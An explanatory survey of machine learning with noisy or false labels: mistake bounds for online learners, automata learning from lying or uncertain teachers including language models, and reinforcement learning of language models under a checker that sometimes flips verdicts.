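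For a class of dimension d with at least two rules, the best randomized learner makes k + Θ(√(kd) + d) mistakes in expectation. The k is unavoidable because the teacher can contradict the target k times even after the learner has identified it. For a class with only one rule, the optimum is exactly k mistakes, whether or not the learner randomizes. The best deterministic learner makes at most twice the best randomized learner's expected number of mistakes, because it can always give the answer the randomized learner is more likely to give, and would then err only in rounds where the randomized learner had at least a 50% chance of erring.

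With N = 1,024 rules and k = 10 wrong labels, an earlier bound that Filmus and colleagues cite, k + ½ log₂ N + √(k ln N), limits the expected number of mistakes to 23.3, though a single run may exceed the average. By comparison, every deterministic learner can be forced to make 32 mistakes on some classes.

### When nobody knows k

Cesa-Bianchi, Helmbold and Panizza (1998) warn that Binomial Weights can fail if the best rule makes more than the assumed k errors. With k set to 10, an eleventh disagreement with the labels can permanently remove the target, as a single one does in Halving. Weighted Majority with weights halved after each error doesn't use k, so its bound holds however many errors occur.

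The learner can also start Binomial Weights with k = 1, then double k and restart whenever no variant is left. Each run can fail only after at least k + 1 wrong labels. If the runs with k = 1, 2 and 4 all fail, they have therefore received at least 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 wrong labels, and the run with k = 8 must then succeed. The learner can make 14, 18, 24 and 34 mistakes in the four runs, or 90 in total.

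| Learner | Uses k? | Most mistakes with 10 wrong labels | Most mistakes with 12 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving with restarts | No | 120 | 142 |
| Binomial Weights, doubling its guess | No | 90 | 90 |
| Weighted Majority, factor ½ | No | 48 | 53 |
| Weighted Majority, factor 0.29 | Only to choose the factor | 44 | 49 |
| Binomial Weights set to k = 10 | Yes | 40 | No guarantee |

Binomial Weights makes only eight fewer mistakes than the version of Weighted Majority that needs no estimate. It is worth using only if someone has verified enough labels to be confident of the limit on wrong ones.

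A randomized learner can lose less by not knowing k. Filmus and colleagues run the optimal randomized learners for every possible k side by side and combine them with an existing algorithm called Squint. If M is the optimum for the true value of k, the combination expects at most

$$M+O\!\left(\sqrt{M\log\big((k+1)\log M\big)}\right)$$

mistakes. The extra term becomes small relative to M as M grows. Whether a learner could do better without knowing k is an open question.

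### Counting mistakes against the truth

People who use a learner usually care about how often it is wrong, not how often it disagrees with the teacher. In the worst case for Halving with restarts, ten of the 120 recorded mistakes are correct answers that the teacher rejected. A mistake can also go unrecorded, when the learner and the teacher give the same wrong answer. The two counts can differ only in rounds with a false label, so the gap between them is at most k.

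For Weighted Majority, a closer look at those rounds gives a better limit. Suppose the learner changes its weights only after a mistake, which leaves the bound unchanged. If it disagrees with b of the false labels and agrees with the other a, the target loses weight only b times, so the learner makes at most 2.41(b + log₂ N) mistakes against the teacher. Of these, b were right answers. Removing them and adding the a wrong answers that the teacher accepted gives at most

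$$a+1.41\,b+2.41\log_2 N\;\le\;1.41\,k+2.41\log_2 N$$

true mistakes. With ten wrong labels, the learner is actually wrong at most 38 times, compared with up to 48 mistakes against the teacher.

The distinction matters much more when errors keep arriving at a constant rate. At 2%, a sequence of 100,000 labels contains about 2,000 false ones, and the bound for Weighted Majority with halved weights rises to about 4,840. Even a better learner's mistakes against the teacher keep growing with the sequence, because the target itself disagrees with every false label. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz prove in *Agnostic Online Learning* that a randomized learner that knows there are at most 2,000 false labels can expect at most 2,173 mistakes against the teacher, 173 more than the target makes. The bound holds wherever an adversary puts the errors, as long as it chooses each label without seeing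 the learner's answer.

If the errors are independent, the number of true mistakes can stay finite even though the number of false labels doesn't. The case of two rules shows why. Only inputs on which the two rules differ matter, and the learner follows whichever rule has matched more of the labels on those inputs. If each label is wrong with probability η, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that n labels fail to favor the target is at most e^(−n(1−2η)²/2). Adding these probabilities over all n gives the limit

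$$\text{expected true mistakes}\le\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}e^{-n(1-2\eta)^2/2}=\frac{1}{1-e^{-(1-2\eta)^2/2}}.$$

At η = 0.25, that is 8.5 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

For a finite class of N rules, Ben-David and colleagues prove that some learner can limit the expected number of true mistakes to

$$\frac{\ln N}{1-2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}.$$

The error rate may vary between rounds as long as it never exceeds η. With 1,024 rules and η = 2%, the limit is 9.6 expected mistakes, even if the learner receives 2,000 false labels. The limit rises to about 50 at 24.5%, about 202 at 37% and about 1,383 at 45%.

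Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023), in *Robust Online Classification*, reach a similar result with a limit proportional to log N/(1 − 2η)², which has the same noise factor as Angluin and Laird's bound for random samples. They also extend it to more than two labels and to other kinds of noise. The limit then depends on how easily the learner can tell apart the labels that two different true answers would produce. They measure this with the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. If the distance is always at least g, then for any finite class some learner makes at most on the order of (log N)²/g true mistakes in expectation, and for some classes every learner makes at least on the order of log N/g.

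For an infinite class of dimension d, Ben-David and colleagues replace ln N with d ln T, where T is the number of rounds, so the limit grows with the logarithm of T. They also give classes for which no learner can avoid growth of that order. The share of wrong answers still falls toward zero as T grows, because multiplying T by ten adds only about 2.3d to the numerator.

The number of true mistakes grows faster if some rounds have error rates close to one half. Suppose the share of rounds with an error rate within r of one half is at most proportional to r. Wu and colleagues show that if the learner doesn't know the individual rates, true mistakes over T rounds can grow as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even for a finite class, so they no longer have a fixed limit.

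All of these results assume that errors are fresh and that the right label is more likely than the wrong one on every input. If a persistent error or a shared bias breaks these assumptions, an adversary can keep presenting the affected input, and even the number of true mistakes can grow without limit.

### The Perceptron and one very costly label

One wrong label can cause the Perceptron, a simple learner for halfspaces, to make many more than two extra mistakes. The Perceptron starts with the weight vector w = 0 and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, where x is the input. After a mistake on an input x with label y, it adds yx to w. An inner product of zero counts as a mistake.

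Suppose every input has length at most 1, and the target is a vector u of length 1 that puts every input on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least γ. In symbols, y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ γ for every true label y. The hinge loss measures how far an example falls short of that margin:

$$\ell=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{y\langle u,x\rangle}{\gamma}\right).$$

Ben-David and colleagues note that most earlier mistake bounds for linear separators use this loss. The Perceptron's bound follows from two facts about its weights. Each update happens when y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ 0, so

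$$\|w+yx\|^2=\|w\|^2+2y\langle w,x\rangle+\|x\|^2\le\|w\|^2+1,$$

and after M mistakes w has length at most √M. Each update also increases ⟨u, w⟩ by y⟨u, x⟩, which is at least γ(1 − ℓ). If L is the total hinge loss over the mistakes, then ⟨u, w⟩ is at least γ(M − L). Since u has length 1, ⟨u, w⟩ can't exceed the length of w, so

$$\gamma(M-L)\le\sqrt M,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \sqrt M\le\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac1\gamma+\sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma^2}+4L}\right).$$

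When every label is true, L is zero and the Perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes, or 100 if γ = 0.1. A flipped label on an input at distance m from the boundary has a hinge loss of 1 + m/γ. With γ = 0.1, the loss is 2 for an input at the margin and 11 for one at distance 1. One flipped label at distance 1 therefore raises the bound from 100 to 121, and ten raise it to 276. If all ten are at the margin, the bound rises only to 137.

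This extra cost isn't just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the first input is u itself. With its true label of +1, the Perceptron updates its weights to u. Now let later inputs, whose true label is also +1, alternate between

$$0.1u+0.995v\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1u-0.995v,$$

where v is a direction at right angles to u. The Perceptron classifies all of them correctly, so it makes one mistake in total. If the teacher flips the first label, the weights become −u instead. Each later mistake moves them back by only 0.1 in the direction of u, so the Perceptron makes 12 more mistakes before it classifies both inputs correctly. One false label has raised the total from 1 to 13. An adversary that waits for the Perceptron to recover before flipping the label of u again can cause 112 mistakes with ten false labels.

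A false label does the most damage when the input is far from the boundary. Such an input should be easy to judge, so a person is unlikely to get it wrong by chance, but a data-entry error or an inverted rating scale can flip its label as easily as any other.

Ben-David and colleagues avoid this cost by counting margin mistakes instead of hinge loss. An example counts as one margin mistake if the target gets its label wrong or is right by less than γ, so a flipped label counts once, however far its input is from the boundary. If the target makes at most k margin mistakes in T rounds, a randomized learner exists that expects at most

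$$k+\frac{\sqrt{2k\ln T}}{\gamma}+\frac{\ln T}{\gamma^2}$$

mistakes against the teacher. With γ = 0.1 and 1,000 false labels in 100,000 rounds, the limit is about 3,670, compared with 12,100 for the Perceptron. With only ten false labels, it is about 1,310, and the Perceptron's limit of 276 is much better.

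## Learning by queries when the answers may be false

Unlike an online learner, which takes inputs as they come, a query learner chooses its questions, so it can check a doubtful answer by repeating the question or by asking a related one whose answer would expose the error. Repeating the question is enough when the teacher's errors are independent each time. When the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time, the learner has to rely on related questions, and the main guarantees for that case assume that every counterexample is true. A learner that may also receive false counterexamples needs a different method and stronger assumptions about how the teacher errs.

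### Asking again

Angluin and colleagues describe Sakakibara's 1991 repetition technique as a general way to convert any query learner that works with true answers into one that tolerates false answers. The number of repetitions is calculated in the same way as the size of a panel of independent raters, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of different questions.

Some learners can't repeat a question. Angluin and colleagues cite 1995 work by Dean and others on a robot that maps its surroundings with faulty sensors. The robot has to move between observations, which may change its position, and it has no way to return to the start. Dean's group found an efficient learner for this case, but it must be given in advance a sequence of actions whose observations distinguish the robot's possible positions.

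Repeating a query also relies on the teacher answering the question the learner asked. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (2023) separates output noise, which changes only what the learner sees of the answer, from input noise, which changes the question before the system processes it, so that the system gives a true answer about the wrong input. The paper's learner looks for answers that conflict with one another and doesn't assume a specific model of either kind of noise. The paper reports that this makes learning much more efficient.

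### One false answer in Angluin's table

Repeating a question does not reveal a persistent error, so the error can do a lot of damage before the learner detects it. One learner vulnerable to this is L*, which Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in.

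*Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) defines the table of membership answers that L* keeps. Each row stands for a prefix and each column for a suffix, and the cell holds the teacher's answer for the prefix followed by the suffix. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. The learner keeps one prefix for each state it has found and fills in a row for every one-letter extension of those prefixes. An extension whose row matches none of the kept prefixes' rows reveals a new state. Once every extension has a match, the learner builds an automaton from the table and submits it. A counterexample then supplies a new suffix that separates two prefixes the table had treated as equivalent.

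If all answers are true, this process eventually ends, because each kept prefix leads to a different state of the target, which has finitely many states.

Suppose the target automaton accepts the strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. It needs two states, one for even and one for odd. L* queries the empty string, a, b, aa and ab. If the answers are true (yes, no, yes, yes, no), it finds both states and submits the correct automaton after these five queries.

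Now suppose the teacher wrongly rejects aa. The row for aa then matches the row for a, so the learner concludes that a second a changes nothing. It submits an automaton that rejects every string containing an a. If the teacher truthfully returns the counterexample aba, which the target accepts, the learner finds that the suffix "a" separates ab from a and adds that suffix as a column.

| Prefix | Answer with nothing added | Answer with "a" added | True answers |
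|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no | yes, no |
| a | no | **no** | no, yes |
| b | yes | no | yes, no |
| aa | **no** | no | yes, no |
| ab | no | yes | no, yes |

Both bold answers are false and come from the single question about aa, which fills two cells. One wrongly suggests that aa leads to the same state as a, and the other that ab leads to a different state from a. The learner now has three states for a target with two. If the teacher keeps returning counterexamples other than aa, the automaton grows to five states and then accepts every string with an even number of a's except aa.

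With more false answers, the table may keep growing. If the teacher is wrong about a random 5% of strings, the rows of two prefixes that lead to the same state differ in 9.5% of columns on average. The rows match completely 37% of the time with ten columns and 14% with twenty. Each mismatch looks like a new state, so the number of states in the target no longer limits the size of the table.

### Treating false answers as exceptions

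The five-state automaton is wrong, but it is correct for a slightly different target that treats aa as an exception. Angluin and colleagues built a general method on this observation. In their model, an adversary picks a set of inputs on which membership answers go wrong, and repeating a query never changes the answer. The teacher may lie about those inputs (a malicious membership query) or say "I don't know" (a limited membership query). The method depends on the teacher always answering equivalence queries truthfully, because only a true counterexample can expose a persistent lie.

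The table-size of the set of strings affected by lies is at most L. Table-size is the number of strings in the set plus their total length, so a lie about aa alone has a table-size of 3. When all inputs have the same length, it is enough to limit the number of inputs the teacher gets wrong.

The method takes any learner that works with true answers and adds two lists, one of counterexamples and one of membership answers. Before asking about an input, the learner checks whether that input has already appeared as a counterexample, and if so uses that label. When a new counterexample contradicts an earlier membership answer, the learner knows that the answer was false, so it discards everything except the counterexamples and starts again.

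In the example, the five-state automaton differs from the target only on aa, so the teacher has to return aa. The learner records that the target accepts it, throws away the table and restarts. This time all the answers it receives are true, and it finds the two-state automaton.

The same reasoning works in general. Until the learner catches a lie, every answer it has received is consistent with the target with its labels reversed on the inputs the teacher has lied about. If this altered rule belongs to the hypothesis class and isn't much larger than the target, the original learner finds it in a reasonable time. When the learner submits it, the only possible response is a counterexample that exposes a lie. Each restart permanently removes at least one lie, so there are at most L restarts.

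This argument requires a class that is closed under exceptions, meaning that reversing a few of a rule's labels gives another rule of similar size in the class. Finite automata have this property. Decision trees, which classify an input by testing one feature after another, also have it because each exception adds at most as many tests as there are features. The learner for decision trees must also be able to submit rules from outside the class.

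### Using what one answer implies about others

A monotone DNF formula answers 1 when an input has every feature on at least one of the formula's lists. These formulas aren't closed under exceptions. Adding a feature to an input can never change the answer from 1 to 0, so changing a formula's answer on one input can require changing it on others. The same restriction lets true counterexamples correct false answers about other inputs, and Angluin and colleagues used this to design a faster learner.

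Suppose the target answers 1 when features A and B are both present. The learner receives a true counterexample with features A, B and C and removes features one at a time to find which are necessary. The teacher correctly answers 0 for B and C together, but falsely answers 1 for A and C. The learner therefore moves to A and C, finds that neither feature is enough alone, and adds "A and C" to its formula. If the teacher later returns the input with A, C and D as a counterexample, whose true label is 0, the learner can infer that the correct answer for A and C is also 0. It then deletes "A and C" from its formula and no longer needs to ask about that input, so the teacher can't repeat the false answer.

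For n features, m lists in the target and ℓ inputs with false answers, this learner needs at most m + ℓ(n + 1) counterexamples. With 20 features, five lists and three inputs with false answers, the bound is 68, compared with five when every answer is true. If the teacher says "I don't know" about those three inputs instead of lying, eight counterexamples are enough.

Other learners ask related questions when errors are random but persistent. Angluin and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Ron and Rubinfeld, whose learner finds an approximately correct finite automaton even when a high proportion of membership answers are wrong. Its guarantee applies to inputs drawn uniformly at random. An adversary who chooses which answers to falsify can do far more harm than random errors, so the exact learners tolerate far fewer errors.

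### When a few lies make learning very expensive

Angluin and colleagues also constructed a class in which the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of lies. For example, suppose there are 20 items and each target is defined by three of them. There are 1,140 possible selections, each with its own code. The target has value 1 on its three items and on its code, and 0 on everything else.

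If every answer is true, the learner can identify the selection by asking about all 20 items. If the teacher answers "I don't know" for three of them, at most eight selections remain possible, so 28 queries are enough. But suppose the target selects three items and the teacher answers 0 for all 20. Only three answers are lies, but the learner gains no information. Whenever it submits a wrong selection, the teacher can return that selection's own code as a true counterexample, which rules out only that selection, so the learner may need 1,139 queries. If the target selects ten items, the learner may need 184,755 queries with ten lies, but at most 1,044 with ten "I don't know" answers.

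The exceptions method doesn't help because every rule in the class selects exactly three items, so reversing one label produces a rule outside the class. The difficulty comes mostly from restricting the learner to rules in the class. If the learner could submit the rule that answers 0 everywhere, and then add each counterexample to it, every counterexample would be one of the target's items or its code, and the learner would identify the target after at most three.

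Omissions can also increase the number of queries a learner needs. A learner can respond to each "I don't know" by splitting into two copies, one that assumes the answer is 1 and one that assumes 0. If it normally needs 20 queries and receives three omissions, this takes at most 146 queries, and Angluin and colleagues give a class in which 143 are necessary. Stan and colleagues avoid splitting by leaving the unknown cells as variables and using a logic solver to fill them in consistently. Their teacher says "I don't know" when acceptable rules disagree about a string. It can still give partial information, such as that any acceptable rule that accepts one string must also accept another.

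### Questions people can't answer

People gave inconsistent answers about the blurred digits in Lang and Baum's experiment, and psychologists commonly find the same inconsistency when people try to say exactly where a concept ends. Angluin and colleagues therefore also define a looser standard of success, which lets the final rule classify an input either way if the teacher answered "I don't know", since it doesn't matter whether the program calls a blur a 5 or a 7 when people can't tell which it is.

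The experiment also suggests that a company planning queries might underestimate how often its raters will answer them wrongly if it measures their error rate on ordinary inputs. A query learner often gains most from questions close to the boundary it is trying to locate, and people find those questions hardest.

### Learning from false counterexamples

All of these methods fail if the teacher can return a false counterexample, because they store its label as certain. Reported failures are often the least reliable feedback, for example when users flag a language model's responses in the release cycle that Braverman and colleagues describe. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) allows both false reports of failure and false acceptances. In each round, the learner proposes a rule, and the teacher answers correctly with probability p > 1/2. Otherwise,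 an adversary chooses the answer.

Each rule is a node in a graph. An edge joins rule s to rule s′ if the teacher may suggest s′ as an improvement on s, and edges can have different lengths. Whoever designs the learner must choose the graph so that every correct suggestion lies on a shortest path from the proposed rule to the target. The teacher doesn't need to know that the graph exists.

The eight threshold rules from the Halving example form a graph that is a line from rule 1 to rule 8. If the learner proposes rule 5 and the teacher returns a point with the label 0, the target's threshold must be higher, so the answer directs the learner toward rule 6. If the label is 1, the answer directs the learner toward rule 4.

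The learner starts by giving every rule a weight of 1. Each round, it proposes a rule that minimizes the weighted sum of distances to all the others. No answer can then point toward more than half of the total weight. If one did, moving one step in that direction would bring the learner closer to more than half of the weight and farther from less than half, which would lower a sum that was already at its minimum. After each answer, the learner multiplies the weights of the rules consistent with it by p and all other weights by 1 − p. If the teacher accepts the proposal, only the proposed rule is consistent.

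Let the target be rule 6 and p = 0.75. As in the Halving example, the first answer is a false counterexample at point 4.

| Proposed rule | Answer | Rule 6's share of the total weight afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lower (false) | 6.25% |
| 3 | Higher | 10% |
| 4 | Higher | 16.7% |
| 5 | Higher | 25% |
| 6 | Accepted | 50% |

The false answer reduces the target's share from 12.5% to 6.25% but doesn't eliminate it, and four true answers are enough to raise it to half. The learner then marks rule 6 as a candidate.

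When the learner has to label a fixed set of inputs, each possible labeling is a node, and labelings that differ on one input are neighbors. The best proposal gives each input the label with the greater total weight among the labelings. Relative to the others, a labeling that disagrees with the feedback has its weight multiplied by (1 − p)/p, which is one third at p = 0.75. This is very close to Weighted Majority, and Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe note that their framework recovers a close variant of standard online learners.

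### The cost of each uncertain answer

Without errors, Halving's argument gives at most log₂ N rounds for N rules. With errors, the learner can compare how fast the total weight and the target's weight fall. The total falls by at least half per round on average, so after K rounds it is at most about N/2^K. The target's weight is multiplied by p in about pK rounds and by 1 − p in the rest. It therefore falls to about 2^(−H(p)K), where

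$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the entropy of a correct-or-incorrect answer. The target must stand out once its weight would otherwise exceed the total, which happens when

$$K>\frac{\log_2 N}{1-H(p)}.$$

For 1,024 rules, this gives 10 rounds without errors, about 53 at p = 0.75, and about 203 at p = 0.63. When p is close to one half, the number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², the same noise factor as for random examples.

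Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal (2017), who developed the underlying search method, note in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* that no learner can improve on the main term in general, even for rules on a line. A yes-or-no answer that is right with probability p provides at most 1 − H(p) bits of information, and identifying one of N equally likely rules takes log₂ N bits.

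These figures leave out smaller terms that matter when N is only 1,024. The learner runs the weighting procedure once on all rules and again on the candidates it has marked. It then proposes each remaining candidate many times and returns one that the teacher accepts at least half the time. To keep the overall chance of failure to 5%, this last check alone needs at least 37 proposals per candidate when p = 0.75 and at least 137 when p = 0.63.

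The framework is most useful when there are so many possible rules that simply applying each correction is inefficient. Suppose a learner proposes a ranking of ten items and a user points out two neighboring items in the wrong order. If the learner just swaps them and asks again each time, it can need 45 rounds. The graph method treats each of the 3,628,800 possible rankings as a node and needs at most 21 rounds if all answers are true, or about 115 at p = 0.75, again counting only the main term. It also works when a search engine takes a click on a lower result to mean that the result belonged above the ones the user skipped. It fails if users may suggest swapping any two items, however far apart, because no graph then meets the shortest-path condition.

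A learner that asks few queries may still need a long computation. Keeping a weight for every ranking soon becomes impractical. When all feedback is true, the learner can instead work from random samples of the rankings that remain possible. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that with false feedback, no efficient sampler works for every error rate unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers doubt.

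### What a human teacher may not provide

The guarantee assumes that errors in different rounds are independent. If the same errors persist, the final check is useless because the teacher repeats the same wrong verdict. In the threshold example, a teacher who always believes that point 4 has the label 1 could return that point as a counterexample to every proposal above rule 4, including the target. The same teacher could correctly reject rule 4 by returning point 5, so the learner would keep moving between rules 4 and 5.

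The learner also needs to know p, or at least a safe lower limit. An adversary may choose to answer correctly, so a teacher who is right more often than p does no harm. Overestimating p is much more dangerous than underestimating it. If the learner assumes 0.75 and the true figure is 0.63, the target's weight can fall slightly faster than the bound on the total, so the proof gives no guarantee however long the learner runs. If it assumes 0.63 and the true figure is 0.75, the main term is about 71 rounds instead of 53. The limit has to hold for every proposal, not just on average. Raters who are usually right but mostly accept one persuasive wrong answer would violate it.

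The target also has to be among the rules that the learner considers. If it isn't, the weights can still concentrate on some rule, but a teacher with independent errors will usually reject that rule in the final check. The procedure then reports failure instead of returning a wrong rule.

Errors timed by an adversary are harder to handle than independent errors. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues summarize the known results for Ulam's game of questions with lies. If an adversary may falsify one third or more of all the answers, no questioner can be sure of finding the target. If the limit on the fraction of lies applies at every point in the game, so that the adversary can't use most of its lies early, the questioner can find the target when that limit is any fraction below one half.

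### Experiments with noisy devices

Without such protection, L* may still recover a good rule. In "Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise", Khmelnitsky, Haddad and Ye (2022) added noise to a finite automaton's answers. They then used the approximate version of L* to learn from this noisy device, to see whether the learned automaton would be closer to the original than the device was.

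Khmelnitsky and colleagues tried three kinds of noise. One reversed the device's answer on each string with a small probability, another changed letters in the string before the device classified it, and the third combined the original automaton's answer with a second, systematic one. L* did well when the noise was random and poorly when it was structured. A likely reason is that no small automaton can reproduce scattered random exceptions, so one that fits most of the answers tends to resemble the original, whereas L* can learn a systematic pattern as part of the automaton. They also proved that random noise almost surely turns the device's language into one that no computer program can list.

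In place of equivalence queries, the approximate version of L* uses Angluin's random tests and stops at the first disagreement. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026), which learns automata from neural networks, gives the number of tests for the i-th proposal as

$$n_i=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right).$$

If the i-th proposed rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, it passes all n_i tests with probability at most δ/2^i. These probabilities sum to at most δ over all proposals. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first proposal needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993.

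This guarantee requires true membership answers. If the teacher mislabels a random 1% of strings, a correct rule passes 369 tests only about 2.5% of the time. Otherwise, a false membership answer becomes a false counterexample. A learner that simulates equivalence queries with membership queries therefore can't assume that counterexamples are always true when membership answers may be false. If errors occur independently each time a question is asked, the learner can fix this by repeating suspicious questions. If the same errors recur, it can count disagreements instead of stopping at the first, as in learning from random examples, but it can't tell from the count which disagreements are real.

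### Language models as teachers

Some of this work now uses language models as teachers, and their answers may also be false. *Learning Tree Automata with Term Rewriting* (2026) notes that when a language model answers the questions, the learner has to approximate an equivalence query with many membership queries and may return an automaton that doesn't match the target.

The CAPAL algorithm, which Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) present in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, learns finite automata from a teacher of this kind. It assumes that the teacher's membership answers are fixed but sometimes wrong, while counterexamples are always valid. CAPAL stores the first answer to each question and never asks again. Where L* treats any difference between two rows as proof of different states, CAPAL compares the rows over many suffixes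 and separates two prefixes only if they disagree in more than a share

$$2\bar\eta(1-\bar\eta)+\tau$$

of the columns. Here η̄ is an upper limit on the teacher's error rate, and the first term is the share of disagreements that errors alone would cause. The margin τ allows for chance and shrinks as the number of suffixes grows, down from a preset maximum.

With an error rate of 5% and 200 suffixes, errors cause disagreements in 9.5% of columns on average. A margin of 9.6 points, which corresponds to a 5% significance level in CAPAL's formula, puts the threshold at about 19%. In the example with an even number of a's, the false answer about aa would change only one of the 200 cells in each affected row, so it would not make CAPAL merge or split any states. The two real states disagree on every suffix, so CAPAL would easily tell them apart.

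This tolerance means CAPAL can miss real but rare differences between states. At these settings, two states have to differ on roughly 12% of the suffixes before their expected disagreement passes the threshold. Counterexamples have to reveal smaller differences. CAPAL lets a counterexample's label override the stored answer, and uses the counterexample to look for a suffix that separates states it has wrongly joined. Chen and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if equivalence answers are perfect, and report that it needs substantially fewer membership queries on several benchmarks.

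*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) applies CAPAL to an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A user might tell the agent to collect diamonds but sleep at night. GPT-5.5 judges whether sequences of events comply with the instruction, and CAPAL builds an automaton from those judgments. The agent then acts according to the automaton, and the game supplies a counterexample when the result doesn't match the goal. For lasting restrictions such as sleeping at night, a person can supply counterexamples too.

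The agent found a diamond and obeyed the restriction in all five trials of the diamond task. Four versions of competing agents that write their own programs never did both in the same trial. With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate runs from 48% to 100%. One of the researchers had supplied eight counterexamples to teach the sleeping rule, so the result doesn't show how well CAPAL handles the language model's errors without that help.

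In a separate test of how often a faulty automaton would be falsely accepted, the researchers introduced faults into correct automata and checked whether playing the game revealed them. It did in 93.6% of cases on average, but in only 49% for the automaton that mined emerald ore.

CEDAR has no protection against false counterexamples from people. If a user misunderstands the instruction and labels a sequence wrongly, the label overrides the language model's answer, and CAPAL learns the wrong automaton. If the user and the language model share the same misunderstanding, their answers agree and nothing exposes the mistake. The graph method can outvote an occasional false counterexample, but a user who misunderstands an instruction will probably give the same wrong answer every time.

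## Training language models on wrong corrections

Wrong corrections mostly just slow a language model's learning when the errors are random and the checker does better than chance, because later corrections can undo a wrong update. They do more than slow learning when the checker keeps rewarding a wrong answer that the model already tends to give, because training then reinforces that answer.

### How a wrong reward enters an update

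In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model samples several answers to the same question, and a program checks each one by running tests or comparing it with an answer key. In this section, a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker marks correct, and a false negative is a right answer that it marks wrong.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, gives each accepted answer a reward of 1 and each rejected answer 0. It then compares each reward r with the mean and standard deviation of its group:

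$$\text{advantage}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gives eight answers and three are right. With true rewards, each right answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If the checker accepts one of the wrong answers, that answer's advantage rises to 1. The advantage of each right answer falls to 1 and that of each other wrong answer falls to −1, so a single error changes the update for all eight.

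A false positive has more influence on a question that the model can't solve. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker rejects them all, the rewards are equal and the question has no effect on training. If the checker accepts one, that answer receives an advantage of 2.65, about twice what a right answer received in the first group.

### When noise only slows learning

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use this update rule to predict p, the share of a model's answers to a question that are wrong. They assume that the checker accepts right answers with a fixed probability, TPR, and wrong answers with another, FPR. Right answers therefore earn J = TPR − FPR more reward on average than wrong ones. J is Youden's index, which has the same value whether a positive means a correct answer or a failure.

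Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p), turns this into an average difference in advantage of J/σ(p). The update lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer by that difference times p(1 − p), because a group teaches the model little when nearly all its answers are of one kind. A small change in the log-odds then changes p itself by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate of λ, the result is

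$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\lambda\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,\qquad \sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)},\qquad q=\text{TPR}-Jp,$$

where q is the share of answers that the checker accepts.

Everything on the right of the first equation except J and the minus sign is positive, so the direction of change depends on the sign of J. The share of wrong answers falls toward zero if J is positive, rises toward one if J is negative, and has no tendency to change if J is zero. The model must start with some right answers, because training can't reward an answer the model never gives.

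With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The table gives the time, in units of 1/λ, that the equation predicts for the share of wrong answers to fall from 50%.

| Wrong answers remaining | True rewards | J = 0.7 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 times as long |
| 1% | 19.7 | 65 | 3.3 times as long |
| 0.1% | 63 | 584 | 9.2 times as long |

Rad and colleagues suggest that noise multiplies the speed of learning by J, so J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. (One formula in the paper gives the ratio of speeds as 1/J, but their equation implies J.) By that rule, learning with J = 0.7 would always take 1.4 times as many steps. The actual delay keeps growing, because p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with true rewards, but only in proportion to 1/t when the checker sometimes rejects right answers (false negatives).

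The change comes from the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p). With true rewards, σ(p) approaches zero as wrong answers become rare, and dividing by it magnifies their effect on the update. If the checker rejects 20% of right answers, the rewards keep varying even when no wrong answers remain, so σ(p) approaches 0.4 and the magnification disappears. If the checker's only errors are false positives, the magnification and the 1/t² tail remain.

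### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program's tests, then flipped verdicts at random. Each condition had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training | Change from the untrained model |
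|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 points |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim that noisy training would eventually catch up is untested, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge, because every run stopped after the same number of steps, when the noisier ones were still behind.

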